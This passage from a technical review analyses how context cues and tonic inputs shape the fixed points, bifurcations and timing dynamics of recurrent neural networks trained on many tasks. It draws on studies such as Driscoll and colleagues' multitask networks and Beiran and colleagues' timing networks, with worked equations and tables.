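To see how tasks begin to share a motif, Driscoll and colleagues measured the distance between the network's states for two tasks at the end of the context period, just before the stimulus. They then applied the same stimulus in both tasks and measured the angle between the directions in which the states first moved. When the tasks involved similar stimulus computations, the states started closer together and moved in more similar directions. The cue can therefore select a motif partly by placing the state near it before the stimulus arrives. Fixed points used for other tasks can remain in the landscape without interfering, because the state stays away from them.

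In the two category tasks, the network's states started close together and moved in similar directions. Both tasks classify the first stimulus in the same way and differ only in how the network should treat the second. Interpolating between their cues with the stimulus on showed continuous paths of both stable and unstable fixed points. States left the unstable points in a direction roughly perpendicular to the category boundary, so these points pushed the state away from the boundary under either cue.

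Driscoll and colleagues tracked one of these unstable points. It moved only a short distance at each step and remained unstable throughout. They measured the distance across all 128 dimensions to include movement outside the plotted plane.

DelayAnti and ReactPro gave the opposite result. For the same stimulus, the network must respond immediately in ReactPro, while in DelayAnti it must wait and then respond in the opposite direction. The reaction tasks have no go signal, so the fixation input stays on in both cases and only the cue differs. The network's states in the two tasks started far apart and moved in largely separate sets of directions. During interpolation between the two cues, the fixed point nearest the end of the trajectory jumped to a distant location, and its largest eigenvalue crossed one. Driscoll and colleagues inferred a bifurcation and concluded that these tasks use different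 motifs.

### How much a jump shows

The network has to produce no directional output in one task and a clear one in the other, so its final states in the two tasks must differ. This difference alone does not require a bifurcation, because a single fixed point could move from one state to the other, as the points on the memory ring do when the fixation signal ends.

As the opening section explained, the nearest fixed point can also jump without a bifurcation. To see what interpolation would then record, take that section's one-variable equation,

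dx/dt = (1 − x²)(x − s),

and raise s from −0.5 to 0.5 in 20 equal steps, starting the state at zero each time. For the first ten values of s, the state goes to +1. At s = 0 it stays at the unstable point, and for the last ten values it goes to −1. The record shows two large jumps and a change from stable to unstable and back, yet all three fixed points have existed throughout with the same stability. A real network need not start exactly on the boundary to give this result. It only has to be near a saddle when the task period ends.

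The choice of which fixed point to track also affects the comparison. In the MemoryPro and MemoryAnti network, the nearest stable point during the stimulus switches from one attractor to another as the cue changes, so tracking only that point would show a jump. Driscoll and colleagues count the two tasks as sharing their fixed points because the unstable point moves smoothly. For the category tasks, they report that the nearest fixed point, which is stable, was also shared, so that result doesn't depend on the choice. For DelayAnti and ReactPro, the evidence for a bifurcation would be stronger if they had followed both stable points across the whole interpolation.

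Driscoll and colleagues do not claim that any two tasks definitely share no motif, because another path between the same inputs might avoid the bifurcation. With one-hot cues, a simple alternative to the straight path would be to turn the ReactPro cue fully on before removing the DelayAnti cue. If the fixed points changed smoothly along this path, that would establish a connection that the straight path missed. Another jump would not rule out a connection, since other paths would remain untested.

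DelayAnti and ReactPro also start from different states and move in different directions, so their dynamics are likely distinct, but this can't establish whether a bifurcation separates them.

### Silencing a cluster

If a motif depends on a cluster of units, removing the cluster should disrupt the motif's fixed points and impair the tasks that use it. Driscoll and colleagues tested this by setting the output of every unit in a cluster to zero for the whole trial. They measured performance on all the tasks and searched the damaged network for fixed points again.

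One cluster was active mainly during responses from memory, and silencing it impaired only tasks with a delayed response. In MemoryPro and MemoryAnti, the fixed points of the stimulus period hardly moved, and the state still went to nearly the same place. But in the response period, the fixed points no longer rotated into the directions that affect the output. The network still processed the stimulus but could not turn its memory into a response. One would expect this if these units become responsive when the fixation signal ends, as in the softplus example.

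Silencing a cluster associated with anti responses barely changed the fixed points and trajectories of the pro tasks. Driscoll and colleagues report similarly selective effects from silencing clusters associated with each modality, with category memory and with direction memory.

These lesions are more direct evidence than the variance matrix because they change the network instead of only describing its activity. They also explain Yang and colleagues' finding that damage affects groups of tasks. A cluster supports particular fixed points, so damaging it impairs the tasks whose states depend on those points.

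Clusters correspond only approximately to motifs. The number of clusters depends on where the hierarchy of similarities is cut, and Driscoll and colleagues had to silence two adjacent clusters together for each type of memory. Silencing a unit also removes its input to other units, so a lesion can disturb a motif that isn't located in the lesioned cluster.

The lesions suggest that different motifs depend on different groups of units. If so, an additive cue can avoid the limit of the one-population model by changing each group's gain separately. In networks whose motifs lie along combinations of units, the cue would have to change gains more widely across the units.

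### The ring is probably a loop with a single resting point

Marraffa and colleagues reanalyzed a 256-unit network of this kind, with all 20 inputs, under the MemoryPro cue. They used the slow-manifold method from their evidence-integration analysis to look for the structure behind the ring during the memory period. Here the manifold is a two-dimensional surface.

The surface contains the closed loop described in the opening section, on which the state drifts from an unstable fixed point to a stable one. It also contains a third fixed point, which is unstable in both directions along the surface. A standard result on two-dimensional flows says that a loop like this must enclose at least one fixed point, so the third point presumably lies inside it.

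The point enclosed by the loop also differs from the earlier description. Driscoll and colleagues describe the context period as ending at a central fixed point, which they call stable in the two-task network. In the reanalyzed network, a state near an unstable centre would eventually drift out to the loop. It could still stay near the centre during a short context period (at most 0.7 seconds in this task) if it started close enough and the drift was slow.

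When a small change to the weights breaks up an exact ring of fixed points, the result depends on the velocity that the change adds around the loop. If the velocity changes sign, the loop has an even number of fixed points, at least two, which are alternately stable and unstable. If it never changes sign, the state circulates slowly without stopping. Marraffa and colleagues found a loop with two fixed points and suggest that this is the common mechanism of short-term memory in all such trained networks. However, they examined only one memory network, and a loop with four or more fixed points would be just as robust.

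The task itself can hardly distinguish such a loop from a perfect ring. Suppose the remembered direction φ drifts according to

dφ/dt = −k sin φ,

with a stable point at zero and an unstable one at 180 degrees. If 1/k is 5.1 seconds, no direction drifts by more than 18 degrees during the longest memory period in training, which is 1.6 seconds. The network could therefore answer every trial correctly. After 30 seconds, however, a direction that started at 90 degrees would be within half a degree of zero.

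The reanalysis therefore implies that the loop, like the slow manifold in the evidence-integration network, should deform smoothly under a small change in the cue, but that the fixed points on it may not persist. Pairs of them could appear or vanish while the loop continued to hold a direction for a second or two. A search that accepts slow points would find an unbroken ring whether or not this happened. The finding of a shared memory motif can still hold if the motif is the loop rather than the individual fixed points. Marraffa and colleagues did not test this by interpolating between cues.

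### A network whose ring disappears during the response

Hazelden and Shea-Brown (2026), in *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations*, report a different result when the fixation input changes. Their main subject is how bifurcations affect training, but they also trained a network on 15 tasks with the same organisation of inputs and outputs. For MemoryPro, they varied the fixation input in steps from 0 (its response value) to 1 (its memory value) and tracked the fixed points from one step to the next.

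Hazelden and Shea-Brown found a family of marginal fixed points near an interpolation value of 1. Marginal fixed points have a direction along which states neither return nor move away. The states formed a ring that retained the stimulus, which they consider consistent with the earlier memory motif. The ring did not persist through the whole interpolation. At a value of 0, they found a single stable fixed point, and trajectories from different starting states converged toward it.

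This conflicts with the idea that memory and response always share one ring, but it does not contradict any result for a particular network. Driscoll and colleagues found a ring at every intermediate input in a network trained on one task. Training on 15 tasks might have led to a different solution, but the number of tasks probably doesn't fully explain the difference. The lesion study also used a 15-task network, and before the lesion its fixed points did rotate into the output directions during the response. Different training runs may produce different response dynamics.

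The task allows both. A response period lasts between 0.3 and 0.7 seconds, so the network doesn't need a permanent memory of the direction. Suppose the state moves straight toward the centre of the former ring with a time constant of one second. After 0.7 seconds, the output is half its original size but still points in the correct direction, and the score depends only on direction. Training does penalise an output of the wrong size, so a slower collapse would be penalised less.

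The search criteria might also contribute to the apparent difference between the two networks. On a slowly drifting loop, a strict search would find one stable point, while a more tolerant search would find a ring. Measuring how quickly the remembered direction fades during the response period would show whether the networks differ. If the direction lasts much longer than 0.7 seconds, the apparent difference may come mostly from the criteria. Rapid fading would mean that this network responds without a ring attractor.

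Hazelden and Shea-Brown also measured how strongly small changes in the weights would alter the network's activity. In a one-variable system where each step multiplies the state by ν, the state after t steps is νᵗ times its starting value, so its sensitivity to ν is tνᵗ⁻¹ times that value. For ν = 0.9, the factor tνᵗ⁻¹ never exceeds about 3.9, but for ν = 1 it reaches 100 after 100 steps. The sensitivity is therefore high near many bifurcations, where disturbances decay slowly.

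For MemoryPro, this sensitivity peaked in the same range of inputs where the fixed points became marginal or changed stability. Each of the other tasks had its own pattern of high and low sensitivity between response and memory. But a working ring attractor also has an eigenvalue near one, so a peak does not prove a bifurcation. Hazelden and Shea-Brown followed fixed points only for MemoryPro and say that showing reuse between tasks would require further analysis. They also varied the fixation input, not the cue, so their result does not show which fixed points the tasks in their network share.

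### Why networks share with room to spare

Driscoll and colleagues tested whether networks share motifs to save units by training networks that were nearly ten times as large and had no noise in their inputs or units. These networks still shared motifs. The researchers suggest that sharing reflects the steps the tasks have in common, but that training by gradient descent may also contribute.

In *The Simplicity Bias in Multi-Task RNNs* (2023), Turner and Barak studied the effect of training a network on tasks that shared no inputs or outputs. The network had no context cue. The inputs were brief pulses of varying size, and the output required between pulses determined which kind of attractor was useful. Two fixed points were useful for holding one of two values, a line attractor for holding any value, and repeating cycles for oscillating.

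Researchers trained 30 networks on each pair of tasks under different rules for the output of the unused task. When training ignored that output, the tasks shared attractors. In nearly all of these networks, a linear classifier could not separate the activity of the two tasks, even when one task required fixed points and the other required oscillations. The networks developed separate attractors when the unused output had to be zero.

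Turner and Barak attribute the sharing of attractors between tasks to the order in which the attractors appear. At first, the network has a single stable point at zero and returns to it after inputs from either task. Training then strengthens the recurrent weights until one eigenvalue of the weight matrix exceeds one. The point at zero becomes unstable and two stable points appear, as in the pitchfork bifurcation of a single unit. Inputs from either task now lead the network to these points. If the outputs can use these points to solve both tasks, the error falls and training does not push the network to create more attractors.

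This sequence appeared in low-rank networks whose landscapes could be plotted during training. Each drop in error coincided with another eigenvalue passing one. A network that had to perform two memory tasks at once needed a separate state for each combination of stored values, so it developed a second unstable direction and ended with four attractors. When only one task was active on each trial and training ignored the outputs for the other tasks, one unstable direction was enough for two to six tasks.

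This bias toward the simplest sufficient set of attractors would explain why tasks still share attractors in networks with extra units. A larger network could hold separate rings for MemoryPro and MemoryAnti, but once one ring works for both tasks, training is unlikely to produce another.

The comparison is indirect because the 15-task networks do have context cues and all their tasks use the same outputs. Using the same outputs can encourage tasks to share states or prevent them from doing so. MemoryPro and MemoryAnti can use the same state whenever they require the same response, but DelayAnti and ReactPro require different outputs at the same stage of a trial, which favours separate states during training. Turner and Barak conclude that specialised modules may not appear without such pressure. The clusters that Driscoll and colleagues found are compatible with this, since their tasks require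 conflicting responses from the same outputs.

Whether a network's tasks share fixed points also depends on its training history. Turner and Barak took networks that had already developed separate attractors and kept training them without the requirement that had kept the attractors apart. The attractors did not merge, even with added noise. Two networks of the same size that perform the same tasks can therefore differ in which fixed points those tasks share if their earlier training differed.

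## Learning a new task by training only its cue

When a network learns many tasks at once, training adjusts the cues and the recurrent weights together, so the result does not show how much a cue can do by itself. Freezing the recurrent weights and training only a new cue is a more direct test. If a cue can only select dynamics that already exist, the network should learn tasks that recombine familiar steps but fail to learn tasks that need a new step.

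A new cue adds a list of N numbers, c, to the units' inputs. As Haschke and Steil did for small networks, one can choose a state p and work back to the input that makes it a fixed point:

c = σ⁻¹(p) − W p − b,

where b now includes any other constant inputs. Some cue can therefore put a fixed point at any state within the units' range. But choosing p also sets the gains there. For example, a softplus unit with activity pᵢ has a gain of 1 − exp(−pᵢ). These gains and the frozen weights determine the Jacobian, so the cue has no separate control over whether the point is stable. A task also needs more than one well-placed fixed point, since the same cue has to work in every task period and for every stimulus.

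### Parametric biases

Roboticists were training constant inputs long before the multitask studies. Tani and Ito (2003), in *Self-Organization of Behavioral Primitives as Multiple Attractor Dynamics*, taught a robot arm with four joints five movements by guiding its hand through them. Three movements stopped at an end point and two went back and forth. A recurrent network with 20 hidden units and eight context units learned to predict the arm's next position from its current one. The network had four extra inputs, called parametric biases, with values between 0 and 1. It used the same weights for all five movements but different bias values for each.

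Training passed the prediction error back through the network and used it to change both the weights and the biases. At time t, the internal value ρ of a bias changed in proportion to

k₁ Σ δ + k₂ (ρₜ₊₁ − 2ρₜ + ρₜ₋₁),

where δ is the error signal that reaches the bias, summed over a window of about ten steps around t. The second term pulls each value toward the average of its neighbours in time, which keeps the bias nearly constant. A sigmoid function then converts ρ into the bias itself. After 20,000 rounds of training, the biases were mostly flat in the second half of each movement, though they still varied earlier on.

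Tani and Ito kept the weights fixed and switched the biases by hand from the values for one cyclic movement to those for the other, then to those for an end point. The arm's movement changed with each switch. Tani, Ito and Sugita (2004) later reviewed robot experiments with this design, which they call a recurrent neural network with parametric biases.

A resting arm and a cycling arm are on different kinds of attractor. The change of bias may have caused a bifurcation, but both attractors could also exist at both settings, in which case the change only moved the state from one basin to the other. The network also received the arm's actual position at every step of this test, so the attractors are those of the network and arm combined.

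Tani and Ito also tested how much the biases could change a learned movement. They altered one of the cyclic movements, kept the weights frozen, and searched only for the four biases that would reproduce the altered version. When they lengthened the period by 30 percent, the network's period grew by 27 percent. When they reduced the amplitude by 30 percent, the network's amplitude fell by only 5 percent.

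They attribute the failure to having only four adjustable numbers. That can't be the whole explanation, because changing the amplitude requires only one degree of freedom, as does changing the period. The four biases reach the hidden units through weights that were trained for the five original movements. Through those weights, the biases could evidently slow the cycle but hardly shrink it. A one-hot task cue is less restricted, because training can set its input to each unit separately.

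### Does a bias cause bifurcations?

Zhong, Peniak and colleagues (2016), in *Sensorimotor Input as a Language Generalisation Tool*, give a general argument that parametric biases work by causing bifurcations. They simplify the network to a loop of three units, one of which receives the bias PB:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + f(x₃),
dx₂/dt = −x₂ + a f(x₁) + c PB,
dx₃/dt = −x₃ + b f(x₂).

They state that this network has three fixed points, whose positions depend only on PB once training has set a, b and c. They conclude that changing PB changes the qualitative structure of the dynamics.

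The conclusion does not follow, because fixed points can move without changing in number or stability. Zhong and colleagues derive formulas for the positions of the fixed points but do not calculate their stability. They also call the positions "first-order functions" of the bias, although their formulas contain square roots and a cube root of the bias.

The network is small enough to check, taking f to be tanh. Let L be the loop gain, which is ab multiplied by the slopes of tanh at the three units. The eigenvalues at a fixed point satisfy

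(λ + 1)³ = L.

The point is stable if L lies between −8 and 1. Above 1, a real eigenvalue becomes positive. Below −8, a complex pair does. Since the slope of tanh never exceeds one, L can't be larger in size than ab. If ab is between −8 and 1, the network has a single stable fixed point whatever the bias. The bias can cause a bifurcation only if the weights are strong enough:

| Weights | ab | Effect of the bias input, c PB |
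|---|---|---|
| a = b = 0.9 | 0.81 | One stable fixed point at every value |
| a = b = 2 | 4 | Three fixed points between −0.745 and 0.745, one outside that range |
| a = −4, b = 4 | −16 | One fixed point, unstable between −2.18 and 2.18 and stable outside that range |

With a = b = 2, the bias causes the saddle-node bifurcation of the single self-exciting unit. With a = −4 and b = 4, the network oscillates when the bias is weak and comes to rest when it is strong enough, much as the robot arm did. A bias can therefore produce such changes, as argued, but it is a mistake to treat them as automatic. Zhong and colleagues extend the argument to the larger network that controls their robot only by analogy.

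### Four ways to prepare for MemoryAnti

Driscoll and colleagues ran the test on their multitask networks, with MemoryAnti as the new task because each of its periods shares a motif with at least one of the other 14 tasks. They first trained all the weights on a set of other tasks, then froze everything except the MemoryAnti cue. In a network of 256 units, this leaves 256 adjustable numbers, compared with 65,536 recurrent weights. Learning the new cue can't damage the old tasks because it is off during them.

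They compared four kinds of pre-training, with five networks for each:

| Tasks in pre-training | Relevant motifs learned | Learning MemoryAnti through its cue |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 others | Anti response and memory | Successful |
| DelayAnti and MemoryPro | Anti response and memory | About as fast and as accurate as with all 14 |
| DelayPro and MemoryPro | Memory only | Slow and variable, but possible |
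| None | None | Slow or unsuccessful |

The first two conditions show that the number of tasks matters little if the right motifs are present. The comparison between DelayAnti and DelayPro is the most informative because both conditions use two tasks, one of which is MemoryPro. Both should produce a network that can hold a direction, wait and respond, but only the DelayAnti condition teaches it to respond away from a stimulus.

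A constant cue cannot reverse a purely linear network's response to a stimulus, because it shifts the response to every stimulus by the same amount. In a nonlinear network, a cue can reverse the response by changing gains, but only if the network has suitable connections.

Suppose a weak stimulus s reaches a memory unit through several relay units. Relay k contributes wₖ gₖ s, where wₖ is the product of the weights into and out of the relay and gₖ is its gain. For softplus units the gain lies between zero and one, so a cue can weaken a path but can't change its sign. With two paths of strength +1 and −1, silencing the first reverses the effect of the stimulus. If the strengths are +1 and −0.1, the reversed effect can be at most a tenth as large as the original, and if both are positive, no cue can reverse the effect.

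Pre-training on DelayAnti would likely build strong reversing paths. After pre-training on pro tasks alone, a cue would have to use whatever weak reversing paths happened to exist. These could still be enough if the memory starts close to a basin boundary, where a small push can determine which attractor the network reaches. This would fit the slow and variable learning, although the example simplifies the paths in a trained network.

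The lack of a memory is probably a greater obstacle for the networks without pre-training. Most networks in the study began with recurrent weights equal to 0.8 times the identity matrix, so each unit connected only to itself. If the networks without pre-training also started this way, every unit's loop gain was below 0.8 under any cue, and each network had exactly one fixed point for each constant input. The trace of a stimulus would then fade after the stimulus ended, with a time constant of at most five times τ, and no cue could create a ring or a second attractor to preserve it.

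### New fixed points or unused ones?

In a network pre-trained on DelayAnti and MemoryPro, the cue trained for a new task combined the first part of DelayAnti with the last part of MemoryPro. Input interpolation showed that the new task's fixed points connected smoothly to those for DelayAnti during the stimulus period and to those for MemoryPro during the response period. The state also moved in largely the same directions as in the old tasks.

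A network pre-trained on DelayPro and MemoryPro again reused the memory motif. During the stimulus period, however, the state's path overlapped little with its path in DelayPro, and interpolating between the two cues revealed a qualitative change in the dynamics. Driscoll and colleagues concluded that the cue had produced a new anti motif, with a fixed point distinct from the one for DelayPro. The network had therefore learned this motif without any change to its recurrent weights.

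This is good evidence that a cue can do more than choose among the motifs that earlier tasks used. It is less certain that the fixed point itself was new. Driscoll and colleagues again followed only the fixed point nearest the end of the trajectory, and a different fixed point can become the nearest without a bifurcation. The anti attractor could already have existed under the DelayPro cue, in a region that the state never entered.

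To test whether the new cue created the MemoryAnti fixed point, one could track that point while gradually changing the cue input back to DelayPro and keeping the stimulus fixed. If the point survives all the way, the new cue moved the state into an existing basin. If it disappears in a saddle-node bifurcation, the new cue created the attractor, at least along that path.

### Tasks that a cue could not teach well

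Driscoll and colleagues repeated the experiment with each of the 15 tasks held out in turn, and compared the results with networks trained on the held-out task alone with all weights free to change. Networks that had already learned the other 14 tasks improved faster at first on nearly every held-out task. One such network had not been trained on ContextIntegrationModality2, which requires judging stimuli in the second modality and ignoring the first. It learned the task by shifting a fixed point it already used for the first modality, and kept the same plane attractor as its memory.

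This early advantage has more than one source. A pre-trained network can already withhold its response and drive its outputs, which would help with almost any task. Comparing DelayAnti with DelayPro separates this general benefit from the benefit of a particular motif better than comparing a pre-trained network with an untrained one does.

Three tasks looked unusual in the fully trained networks because activity in at least one of their periods resembled that of no other task. Two of them, ReactMatch2Sample and ReactNonMatch2Sample, ended up with worse performance when only the cue could change. In the first, the network has to respond if two successive stimuli have the same direction, and in the second if they have opposite directions. The third, ReactAnti, was easy to learn by either method. An unusual pattern of activity therefore doesn't reliably predict whether a network can learn a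 task by training only its cue. The pattern comes from networks that trained on the task, and a network that learns it later through a cue may solve it differently.

The two match tasks are also harder to learn by training only the cue than their unusual activity suggests. Whenever one was held out, the other remained in pre-training, so the network had already learned to compare two exact directions. Training only the new cue still could not adapt this comparison as well as full training could.

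A network may learn a task poorly even when a suitable input exists, because training can fail to find it. Costacurta and colleagues took low-rank networks that had learned DelayPro, DelayAnti and MemoryPro and retrained only their input weights on MemoryAnti, with inconsistent results. Yet a network that performs MemoryPro well could solve MemoryAnti if the new cue copied the MemoryPro cue and the stimulus input weights changed sign. The network would then receive each stimulus as its opposite and give the anti response, though it could no longer perform the pro tasks correctly. Training did not reliably find this solution or an equally good one. Driscoll and colleagues' networks could not use the sign change because their stimulus weights were frozen, but a cue that training missed might also exist for the match tasks.

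Driscoll and colleagues suggest that brains might learn in two stages. Recurrent connections would form motifs early in life, and later learning would mostly adjust the inputs that recruit them. They also propose using artificial networks to identify the motifs a task needs, then training animals on simpler tasks that teach those motifs.

### Adding cues together

A network can sometimes perform a task without that task's own cue. Yang and colleagues found that their network could perform certain tasks when they replaced the usual cue with a combination of other tasks' cues, some added and some subtracted. The network had already trained on all 20 tasks, so the combined instruction was new but the task was not. In the terms used here, a combined cue for MemoryAnti might be

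c(MemoryPro) + c(DelayAnti) − c(DelayPro).

The difference between the two delay cues would represent the change from pro to anti, and adding it to the MemoryPro cue would apply that change to a remembered stimulus.

We can describe each task with two numbers. Let k be the effect of the stimulus on the response, +1 for pro tasks and −1 for anti tasks. Let m be 1 if the network has to rely on memory and 0 if it does not. If both numbers depend linearly on the cue, the combined cue MemoryPro + DelayAnti − DelayPro gives k = 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 and m = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, as MemoryAnti requires. This combination fails if changing from pro to anti needs a different input in memory tasks than in delay tasks.

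It is surprising that a trained network comes close to meeting this condition. A cue can reverse the effect of a stimulus only because the units are nonlinear, but the same nonlinearity makes the effects of two cues interfere. For the sum to work, the cues must change how the network processes stimuli without much changing each other's effects. Training with a one-hot code does not require this, because each task has its own input and the network never receives two at once.

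Why such sums work is still unexplained, according to Driscoll and colleagues. They found that tasks with similar computations place the network's state in nearby regions, and they think this smooth arrangement is related to the ability to combine cues. But even if similar tasks are close together, the step from DelayPro to DelayAnti could still differ in direction or length from the step from MemoryPro to MemoryAnti. An explanation would also have to show how a combined cue leads the state through the right motifs in the right order.

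Combination is easier to understand when the inputs already separate the parts of a task. Zhong and colleagues trained their robot on commands that paired one number for a verb with another for an object, using nine verbs and nine objects. They left 9, 18 or 27 of the 81 pairs out of training, then tested the network on them. In most cases the robot carried out the missing commands correctly, though the error in its movements rose from 0.0052 with 9 pairs missing to 0.0169 with 27. Training favors treating verbs and objects separately, because each verb occurs with several objects. The command was not a tonic cue, because the network received it only at the first step and then ran on its own predictions.

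Combining cues may also fail because the cues carry too little information. In *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, 20 networks learned five decision tasks, and the cue weights for four of the tasks became highly correlated. The explicit cue was largely redundant for those four but remained important for the fifth, in which the options appeared one after another. Subtracting one of the four similar cues from another would leave a small difference that the networks might never have learned to use.

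Some evidence suggests that animals reuse neural activity in a similar way. In *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025) trained monkeys to switch between three related tasks. They found that the same patterns of neural activity represented relevant information in more than one task, although the patterns were used differently in each. The result supports the idea that brains build tasks from common parts, but the monkeys' neural connections could change throughout training, so it can't show how much of the learning came from new inputs alone.

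## Graded inputs that set speed and frequency

The cues in the previous sections determine which response a network gives, but an input can also determine when it responds. Wang, Narain and colleagues (2018, *Flexible timing by temporal scaling of cortical responses*) trained monkeys to wait either 800 or 1,500 milliseconds after a signal before moving their eyes or pressing a button. Much of the activity in the medial frontal cortex followed the same sequence in both cases, but more slowly during the longer wait. A constant input can similarly slow a recurrent network, either by removing a fixed point or by slowing the motion between fixed points that remain.

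### Slow passage past a vanished fixed point

Close to a saddle-node bifurcation, and in suitable units, the position x along a network's slow direction follows

dx/dt = μ + x²,

where μ is proportional to how far the input is past its critical value. When μ is negative, there is a stable point at −√|μ| and an unstable one at √|μ|. When μ is positive, both are gone, but a state that arrives from below still slows to a speed of μ as it passes zero. The solution is x = √μ tan(√μ t), and the tangent runs through its whole range while √μ t increases by π. Crossing the gap therefore takes π/√μ, which is 31 time units at μ = 0.01 and 63 at μ = 0.0025.

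The single self-exciting unit with w = 2 responds more slowly as its input b approaches the critical value of 0.533 from above. If the unit is resting at −0.958 when the input switches on, it takes about 11 time constants to reach zero at b = 0.6 and about 41 at b = 0.54.

Long delays are also the least reliable. An error of up to 0.001 in μ can change a delay of 31 units to between 30 and 33, and a delay of 63 units to between 53 and 81. If the error takes μ below zero, the state never crosses.

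Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost mechanism*, trained this equation to switch its output on after a time T, with μ as the only adjustable parameter. The state starts at x = 0, halfway through the gap, so it escapes in π/(2√μ), and the ideal μ falls as 1/T². They also found such slow points in low-rank and full-rank networks trained on working-memory tasks. Training sets the delay in their study by changing μ, but a constant input can also change μ while the weights stay fixed.

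In this kind of timer, the state starts moving as soon as the input removes the fixed point. This suits tasks in which the input itself starts the delay, but not tasks in which the network receives a cue and then waits for a separate start signal. Most timing tasks that researchers have given trained networks have a cue followed by a separate start signal.

### Scaling a measured interval

Remington, Narain and colleagues (2018), in *Flexible Sensorimotor Computations through Rapid Reconfiguration of Cortical Dynamics*, used the Ready-Set-Go task. Monkeys saw two flashes, Ready and Set, between 0.5 and 1 second apart. In one context, they then had to look at a target after the same interval, and in the other, after 1.5 times that interval. The colour of the fixation point indicated the context throughout the trial. The intervals the monkeys produced grew with the ones they measured, with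 average slopes of 0.84 and 1.2 instead of the ideal 1 and 1.5, because the animals biased their responses toward the average.

The researchers trained networks of 200 tanh units on the same task. Ready and Set were brief pulses, and a tonic input of 0.3 or 0.4 indicated the context. After Set, the output had to rise and reach a threshold at the target time. Each unit had a time constant of only 10 milliseconds, so the longest target, 1.5 seconds, lasted 150 time constants.

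The trained networks controlled speed in two ways. Within a context, the interval between Ready and Set determined the network's state at Set, which determined how fast the state then changed. Between contexts, the tonic input shifted the whole set of trajectories to another region of state space. The trajectories kept the same arrangement but ran more slowly in the 1.5 context. The two sets were separated by 0.4 to 1.6 times the distance between the trajectories for the shortest and longest intervals in the first context.

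The task does not require this separation. When Remington and colleagues gave the networks the context as a pulse before Ready, the gap was at most 0.04, and the trajectories from both contexts formed one series ordered by target interval. The activity of 324 neurons recorded in the monkeys' dorsomedial frontal cortex resembled that of the networks with the tonic input.

These comparisons describe the shape and speed of trajectories but don't show what slows the state. Doubling the time constant τ would halve the speed everywhere without moving any fixed point. The network model in *Motor Cortex Latent Dynamics Encode Spatial and Temporal Arm Movement Parameters Independently* changes speed this way. The paper suggests that the brain might approximate the effect with a tonic input that drives neurons toward saturation, where their gain is low. Wang and colleagues also attribute the scaling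 in their trained networks to a graded input acting on the units' nonlinearity.

But lower gain is not equivalent to a longer time constant. In the earlier rank-one example, a random cue slowed the motion much more near the unstable point than near the attractors, and it also moved the attractors. A network that relies on saturation therefore needs a way to keep its fixed points in place.

### A ring with four fixed points

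Beiran, Meirhaeghe and colleagues (2023) examined the fixed points directly in *Parametric control of flexible timing through low-dimensional neural manifolds*. They trained networks of 1,000 units with a time constant of 100 milliseconds. In their simplest task, Cue-Set-Go, the size of a tonic cue specified the interval, from 0 for an 800-millisecond interval to 0.25 for a 1,550-millisecond interval. A Set pulse came 400 to 800 milliseconds into the trial, and the output then had to rise steadily and finish at the specified time.

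In a tenth of the training trials, Set never came and the output had to stay at its starting value. The cue was already on during the wait, so a cue that removed the waiting state's attractor would have started the response too early. This task therefore favours a mechanism other than slow passage past a vanished fixed point.

A rank-two network was enough to learn the task, so Beiran and colleagues could plot its dynamics in a plane. They found an attracting ring with two stable points and two saddles on it. The state stays at one stable point until the Set pulse pushes it past a nearby saddle. It then moves slowly around the ring toward the other stable point, and its position on the ring encodes how much time has passed since Set. In Marraffa and colleagues' memory network, however, slow drift around a similar loop erases the stored direction.

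Changing the cue moved the ring to a parallel plane. The four fixed points stayed in nearly the same positions around the ring, but the state moved along it at a different speed. No bifurcation occurred as the cue changed from one trained interval to another.

### Intervals outside the training range

Beiran and colleagues compared low-rank networks with networks whose recurrent weights were free to take any values. To find out whether the tonic cue mattered, they also trained both kinds on Measure-Wait-Go, in which two pulses mark the interval and the network has to remember it through a delay. This task needs a rank of three. A third version added a tonic input that did not give the interval itself but indicated its range, with a value of 0 for 800 to 1,550 milliseconds and 0.1 for 1,600 to 3,100. All the networks learned their tasks and coped with values between those in training. They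 differed on values beyond them:

| Task | Tonic input | Low-rank network | Unconstrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue-Set-Go | Gives the interval | Larger cues produced longer intervals | Stopped producing a rising output |
| Measure-Wait-Go | None | Intervals levelled off near the longest in training | Same |
| Measure-Wait-Go with context | Gives the range | New context values shifted and stretched the range | New context values had little effect |

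Neither low rank nor a tonic input was enough by itself. In Measure-Wait-Go, the low-rank network's activity lay on a sphere, and the network stored the interval as a position along a short line of slow points. Intervals longer than those in training all brought the state to the end of this line, so the network reproduced them as the longest interval from training. A tonic input cannot lengthen the line, but it can slow the motion that follows Set, which lengthens the reproduction of every interval stored there.

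Beiran and colleagues count a smooth, steadily rising relation between cue and interval as extrapolation, which is a weaker requirement than continuing the trained relation in a straight line. In the task with a context input, networks also extrapolated only up to a maximum value, which differed between training runs. The researchers acknowledge that other training constraints might keep activity low-dimensional in a network whose rank is unconstrained, and allow it to extrapolate just as well. The comparison therefore supports a link between low-dimensional dynamics and extrapolation, but low-rank weights may not be essential.

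### Why the cue has to overlap with the recurrent weights

The low-rank equations explain how a cue can slow the state without destroying the ring. Take a network with two pairs of lists and overlaps of 2.6 and 2.4, which are the values in one of Beiran and colleagues' illustrations, and use the S-shaped response from the rank-one example:

dκ₁/dt = −κ₁ + 2.6 G κ₁,
dκ₂/dt = −κ₂ + G (2.4 κ₂ + s).

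Here G is the mean gain and s is the overlap between the cue and the second n vector. With no cue, the stable points are at κ₁ = ±1.92 and the saddles are at κ₂ = ±1.74. A nearly circular ring joins them. Because the two overlaps are nearly equal, the state leaves a saddle at a rate of 0.083 per time constant, about a tenth of the rate at which it returns to the ring from outside.

As in the rank-one network, a cue that overlaps with neither of the n vectors only lowers the gain. If the cue's variance across units is V, the squared radius at each fixed point falls by V. The saddles merge with the unstable point at the centre when V reaches 3.03, and the stable points do the same at 3.67, which leaves one attractor at zero. At smaller V, the angle of the state changes about as fast as it did without the cue. But because the output shrinks with the ring, it reaches a fixed threshold later or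 not at all.

When Beiran and colleagues kept only this kind of input in their trained networks, the networks could no longer time their responses. Performance hardly changed when they kept only the part that overlaps with the recurrent weights.

In the two-variable example, a weak push s leaves the ring almost intact. Let θ be the angle around it, with a stable point at 0° and a saddle at 90° when s is zero. With a mean gain of about 0.4 and a radius of about 1.83, the angle follows

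dθ/dt = −0.08 cos θ (sin θ − s/0.37).

Suppose the Set pulse leaves the state at 80° and the output reaches its threshold at 30°:

| Push s | Angle of the stable point | Time to threshold, in time constants |
|---|---|---|
| −0.09 | −14° | 22 |
| 0 | 0° | 29 |
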